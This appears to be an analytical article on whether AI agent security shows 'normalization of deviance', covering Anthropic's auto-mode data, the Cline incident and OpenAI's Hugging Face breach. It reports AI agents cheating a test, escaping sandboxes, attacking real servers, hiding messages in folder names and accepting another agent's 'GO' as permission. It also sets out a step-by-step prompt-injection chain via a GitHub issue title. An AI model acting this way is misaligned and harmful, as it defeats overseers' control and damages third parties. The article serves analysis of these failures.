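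That closely fits Rehberger's account, although it happened over a single session rather than months. The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, where a mistake would not hurt them, and people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change it wanted to make. From 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands from the experiment.

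The replacement caught far more than people did, as the comparison with 13.6 per cent shows. That makes it hard to see this purely as the normalization of deviance, with users ignoring a safeguard and the vendor making that official. The design of the replacement also partly resembles the address-book rule, because the part that judges each action sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the web pages or files the agent has read.

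Still, the check is itself a model and makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it let 17 per cent through. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. The company wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work.

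There seem to be no comparable public data on other vendors' agents or on people who are not programmers. Anthropic's figures also don't cover the same people for long enough to show whether each uneventful month makes them less careful.

### The theft of Cline's publishing token

In February 2026 an intruder exploited a weakness in an AI agent to attack people who had not agreed to any test. The developers of Cline, a coding assistant with millions of installations, had set up the agent on 21 December 2025 to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. The agent ran on Claude. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went straight into the model's prompt, and the model could run shell commands.

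The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* how an attacker could reach Cline's users. The attacker could write a title instructing Claude to install a software package, which would run the attacker's script. The script would then add more than 10 gigabytes of junk to a store of reusable files that Cline's automated jobs shared. This would cause GitHub to delete the older, legitimate files, and the script could put doctored ones in their place. At about two in the morning, the job that built Cline's nightly release would load the doctored files, and the attacker could take the tokens that Cline used to publish its software. The nightly tokens also worked for ordinary releases. Khan tried the injection on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran the command every time.

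He reported the flaw on 1 January and wrote again three times without getting a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline then tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. About 4,000 people downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the intruder delivered no malicious code.

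Cline confirms that the token was stolen. The thief very likely got it through prompt injection, but this is a little less certain. Khan found traces of tampering in the nightly jobs from 31 January onwards and called the sorting agent "the most obvious path". A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that a bug hunter had found Khan's test attack before Khan published it and used the same injection to steal the credentials.

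Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". Its failure looks more like neglect than the gradual acceptance Vaughan described at NASA, since Cline appears not to have read the warning. Cline had also given the agent broad access from the start, so it had no earlier standard to drift from.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the most serious incident since the essay, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident involved no prompt injection. OpenAI failed to contain the agents, and the monitoring that might have caught them was not running.

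The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service called Artifactory. They found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they left each other messages in the names of its folders. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

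The agents were trying to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings without solving the tasks, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the strings, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

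One episode does resemble prompt injection. An agent paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as permission and carried on. It accepted an instruction from an agent with no authority to give one, and outside attackers exploit the same weakness in prompt injection.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI cancelled their credentials, blocked the flaws it had found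 and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers who handled the July outage had not understood that the agents were communicating, although the on-call staff had recorded it a week earlier.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to what happened before Challenger. People saw a system behave in a way its design ruled out, judged that it could keep running, and applied a partial fix, while the most important detail did not reach those in charge. But this happened in about ten weeks, which is very little time for a culture to change, and it may have been an ordinary failure to pass on information. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the warnings, and the account of the warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

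OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests in question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

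## How the essay was received and whether the Challenger comparison holds

Many people probably learned of Rehberger's argument through Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025) linked to the essay on 10 December 2025, six days after its publication, and quoted several paragraphs. He thought it directly addressed a question he had long had, which was whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack made headlines by causing "real economic harm". He summarised Vaughan's concept loosely, as organisations "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards", which is close to the view she gave up when she found that NASA's staff had followed the rules.

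### Willison's forecast

Rehberger wrote mainly about vendors. Willison applied the idea to users, starting with himself, and predicted when a disaster might come, which Rehberger had not done.

Willison's *2025* (2025), a review of the year in LLMs, has a section on YOLO mode and the normalization of deviance. In it he admitted to running agents with automatic approval "all the time, despite being deeply aware of the risks involved". He wrote that this hadn't harmed him yet, "and that's the problem". He found it tempting because an agent that never stops to ask "feels like a completely different product". OpenAI's Codex has an option with a warning in its name, "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", but users can type "yolo" instead. Willison was less worried about agents that run on a vendor's servers, where they can't damage the user's computer, although they could still leak any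 private code the user gave them.

In early January 2026, Willison joined the technology podcast Oxide and Friends to make predictions for the next one, three and six years. The podcast's *Predictions 2026!!* lists "our own challenger disaster" in coding agent security among his one-year predictions and refers listeners to Rehberger's essay. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) explained that many people, himself included, were running coding agents "practically as root", with full control of the computer. He said that each time his computer came to no harm, he told himself it was fine.

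Willison wrote that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and "every six months it doesn't happen". He had also said of his predictions from the previous January, "With hindsight I did very badly" (Willison, 2026). On the same episode he predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing", which would make the disaster less likely if people used the sandboxes.

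The failure of these forecasts is some evidence of safety. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the chance of a major attack is equally likely to be 10 per cent a month or 1 per cent a month. Twelve quiet months in a row would happen about 28 per cent of the time at the higher rate (0.9^12) and about 89 per cent of the time at the lower one (0.99^12). After such a year, that person should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent. Willison credits Rehberger with the view that the longer people get away with insecure systems, the nearer a disaster comes. That is true only if people respond to quiet periods by giving their agents more access, which raises the monthly chance of an attack.

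On Lenny's Podcast in April 2026, Willison repeated the forecast and said people were using these systems "in increasingly unsafe ways", according to a transcript from Lenny's Newsletter. The episode's page there gives the likely cause as the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send data out. He cited OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's intruder had installed on developers' machines, as an example of public demand. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, noted that hundreds of thousands of people had set up OpenClaw even though it was hard to do, and had overlooked the security problems.

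Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, recalled drawing a firm line between professional work and "vibe coding", in which someone accepts a model's code without looking at it. He thought vibe coding was fine for a personal tool but "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. By May 2026 he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even in production software. He felt guilty about this and saw "an element of the normalization of deviance" in it.

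Willison's account is a clearer example of drift than any of the vendors' cases, because the same person states a standard, departs from it and says that repeated success was the reason. He defended the change by saying that engineers at large companies use other teams' software without reading the code, and that Claude Code kept getting simple jobs right. He conceded that a human team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code doesn't. But if the agents had become reliable enough for such jobs, reading less of their code was a sensible adjustment, and his account fits that explanation about as well as it fits drift.

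The forecast runs until early January 2027. Willison revisited some of his predictions on Oxide and Friends in July 2026, but he gives no verdict on this one in his note on the episode (2026). He set no threshold in his original write-up for what would count as a Challenger disaster, so the forecast is hard to score. The theft of Cline's token fits the mechanism he had in mind, since the thief very likely used prompt injection against a coding agent, but the software that reached developers was harmless. The break-in at Hugging Face made headlines but involved no prompt injection, and the agents belonged to OpenAI, not to careless users.

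Willison (2026) called the Hugging Face attack "science fiction that happened". He suspected that OpenAI had been training a model on thousands of tasks in parallel, and could see how its staff might miss a few agents leaving each other messages. He thought this scale explained the lax monitoring but did not excuse it. Scale is a more ordinary explanation than cultural drift, but it is incomplete because OpenAI's on-call staff had noticed the messages in June.

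### Other readers

Willison's version got much more attention than the original, at least on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. His *2025* post had 940 points there about a month after he submitted it, though it covered dozens of other subjects. One submission of the essay itself, from Embrace The Red, drew one point and no comments in June 2026.

The other responses were few and mostly approving. In the newsletter post *Feeding on Garbage*, wonro reproduced the essay's opening under a statement that agents relying on LLM output "are asking for trouble". PointGuard AI took up the argument on its blog and called the drift "a silent cultural threat", though it sells AI security products and so has an obvious interest in customers believing that. The blogger pythonbynight responded to Willison's predictions out of an interest in words and metaphors, and stressed that the thoughts were "not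 repudiations".

No vendor appears to have replied to the essay, and no named critic seems to have attacked it. That is weak evidence that the argument is right, since the people most likely to disagree may never have read it. The idea was also familiar to programmers. Ten years earlier, Dan Luu's *Normalization of deviance* had applied Vaughan's concept to software companies, describing one that lost perhaps half its new hires within a year and considered this normal.

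### Drift or deliberate choice

One serious objection to the Challenger comparison comes from Vaughan's own theory. The NASA engineers she studied believed the shuttle was safe to launch, whereas OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection unsolved within days of Atlas's release, and the company kept selling it. People who publicly acknowledge a danger and release the product anyway look more like what sociologists call "amoral calculators". As Barkett and colleagues describe that model, decision-makers consciously choose to violate a safety norm when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Vaughan developed her account in opposition to this model.

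The difference affects how to address the problem. A company that weighs costs against benefits will respond to the threat of fines, lawsuits and lost customers, but one that sincerely believes its product is safe may not, because it doesn't expect to face them.

"Amoral" may also be unfair to the vendors. A surgeon who describes the possible complications and then operates with the patient's consent is neither drifting nor cheating. OpenAI makes roughly this defence of its risk labels. The defence doesn't cover people who never saw the label, but a company that overlooks them has still made its choice openly.

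Rehberger could reply that NASA also put the danger in writing. Its engineers documented the erosion openly, and Mulloy formally waived the launch constraint, flight after flight. The paperwork became a routine part of launching. A vendor's warning page could become routine in the same way, with staff adding it to each release as they add the licence terms. So a warning does not show that the people shipping the product still take it seriously.

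In his essay on Embrace The Red, Rehberger starts with the notices under chatbots saying that AI can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, vendors were selling agents while telling customers that the same AI might compromise their computers. He calls this change the normalization of deviance in AI and treats the warnings as a symptom of it. This argument is better than his list of five products because it compares two dates. But the products changed along with the warnings. A chatbot from 2022 couldn't delete a file, so its maker had no reason to warn that it might. The comparison shows that vendors now sell something more dangerous, though they might have decided to do so after careful thought.

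There is also good evidence that knowing about a risk does not keep people careful. Willison has written about prompt injection for years but runs his agents without approval prompts. The more prompts the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had already seen, the less often they refused a dangerous command. However, these are individuals, and Vaughan's theory concerns organisations, where a warning can lose detail as it passes through a chain of managers. The only part of the NASA case that applies to Willison is the inference that a practice is safe because it worked last time.

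Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough to stop drift at companies while the structures that produce it stay in place. They concede that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that their claim is "easier to assert than to verify empirically". They observe that for some AI companies, talking about safety is part of their commercial identity. If so, publishing a warning may do a vendor little harm and even help it sell.

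Much depends on what the vendors' staff believe about the remaining risk. An engineer can accept that prompt injection is unsolved in general and still think that her own product's filters make a serious loss unlikely. She may be right if she is relying on good test results, but if she thinks so mainly because nothing has happened yet, Vaughan's account describes her well. The company would publish the same warning in both cases, so an outsider would need internal documents like those Vaughan used to tell them apart. The objection therefore defeats the claim that vendors have stopped seeing the danger, but leaves open whether they have grown too comfortable with it.

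### Which standard the vendors have left

Normalization of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had one for the booster joints, since its engineers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. AI agents are only a few years old, and their makers have no comparable design rule for how often a hostile email may succeed.

Programmers agreed long before LLMs on the standard Rehberger applies, which is to treat outside input as hostile until it is checked. But they developed it for programs that could keep data and commands separate. An email assistant is useful because it acts on what strangers have written, so a vendor could say that applying the old rule strictly would rule out the product. Rehberger would answer that the assistant's powers should therefore be limited. That seems right for high-stakes actions such as sending files to strangers, where a fixed check adds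 little burden. It is less clear for ambiguous requests such as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund.

Barkett and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Without a mature standard, they write, "industry practice becomes the baseline", so people never recognize as deviant some conduct that would look deviant in an older field. There is some evidence that the baseline is moving. In December 2025 Willison wrote that most coding agents, by default, asked for confirmation before almost every action. Eight months later Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. That change is a departure if the standard is human approval, but an improvement if it is the number of dangerous commands stopped.

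The same difficulty affects one of the most attractive parallels with Challenger, the reversal of the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues say that NASA engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but under schedule pressure those who wanted to wait eventually had to show that it was unsafe. Rehberger's dealings with vendors look similar, since he had to build working attacks before they would fix their products. But software companies have long released products first and repaired them when someone found a flaw, so releasing agents this way did not reverse the burden of proof. Critics can fault the companies for bringing an old habit to products that can do more damage, without relying on Vaughan's theory.

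### Four mechanisms and a test

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues published the fullest attempt to apply Vaughan's concept to AI developers, without citing Rehberger. They focus on the companies that build the most advanced models and say little about prompt injection. They look for four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and then look for the same mechanisms in AI companies.

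Rehberger describes, in his own terms, both production pressure and false assurance from prior success. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At AI companies, it comes from commercial rivalry and from competition between the United States and China. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble after release, which makes both the model and the tests seem sound.

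Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' concerns from reaching the people who decide on releases. The evidence for this is mainly public statements by researchers who resigned, and people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff. A better example is the Hugging Face incident, in which the on-call staff's finding never reached the managers.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies likewise write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. But "erosion" seems the wrong word for this, because Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic", and oversight that has barely begun cannot have worn away. The lack of oversight is therefore not a case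 of drift, though it may be just as dangerous.

The choice of cases limits what the analogy can predict. Barkett and colleagues picked these disasters because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and say the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. If it is that common, finding it at an AI company would be weak evidence that a catastrophe is near. This weakens Willison's one-year forecast more than Rehberger's essay, which sets no date.

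Barkett and colleagues also differ from Rehberger on remedies. He recommends technical limits such as sandboxes and restricted permissions. They want safety staff who can stop a release and do not answer to the managers under pressure to ship, and positive evidence of safety at each stage of a release before the next begins. Both approaches are necessary, since a sandbox offers no protection if a manager under deadline can switch it off. OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause after the most severe alerts unless they can show that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof roughly where Barkett and colleagues want it.

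Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their case. The resignations, the repeated rewriting of companies' safety policies and the gap between test results and real behaviour all fit normalization, they write, but also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose collecting every published version of a company's safety policy, recording whether each change made it stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If a company is learning, changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds that trigger precautions should become stricter or more carefully qualified. Drift should instead produce more permissive wording, changes that follow what competitors do, and increasingly entrenched provisions for adjusting to competitors.

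The material for this test is public, but Barkett and colleagues leave the work to others, and the results may be hard to interpret. AI companies release products so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. A company can also loosen a rule for good reasons. Claude Code's change of default was looser in one respect, because it removed a human check, but it followed new safety information from Anthropic's own experiment. It also made the product more convenient in a competitive market. Someone coding the change from its date and wording could label it a response to either competition or safety information, and would need to see Anthropic's internal messages from before the change to decide between them.
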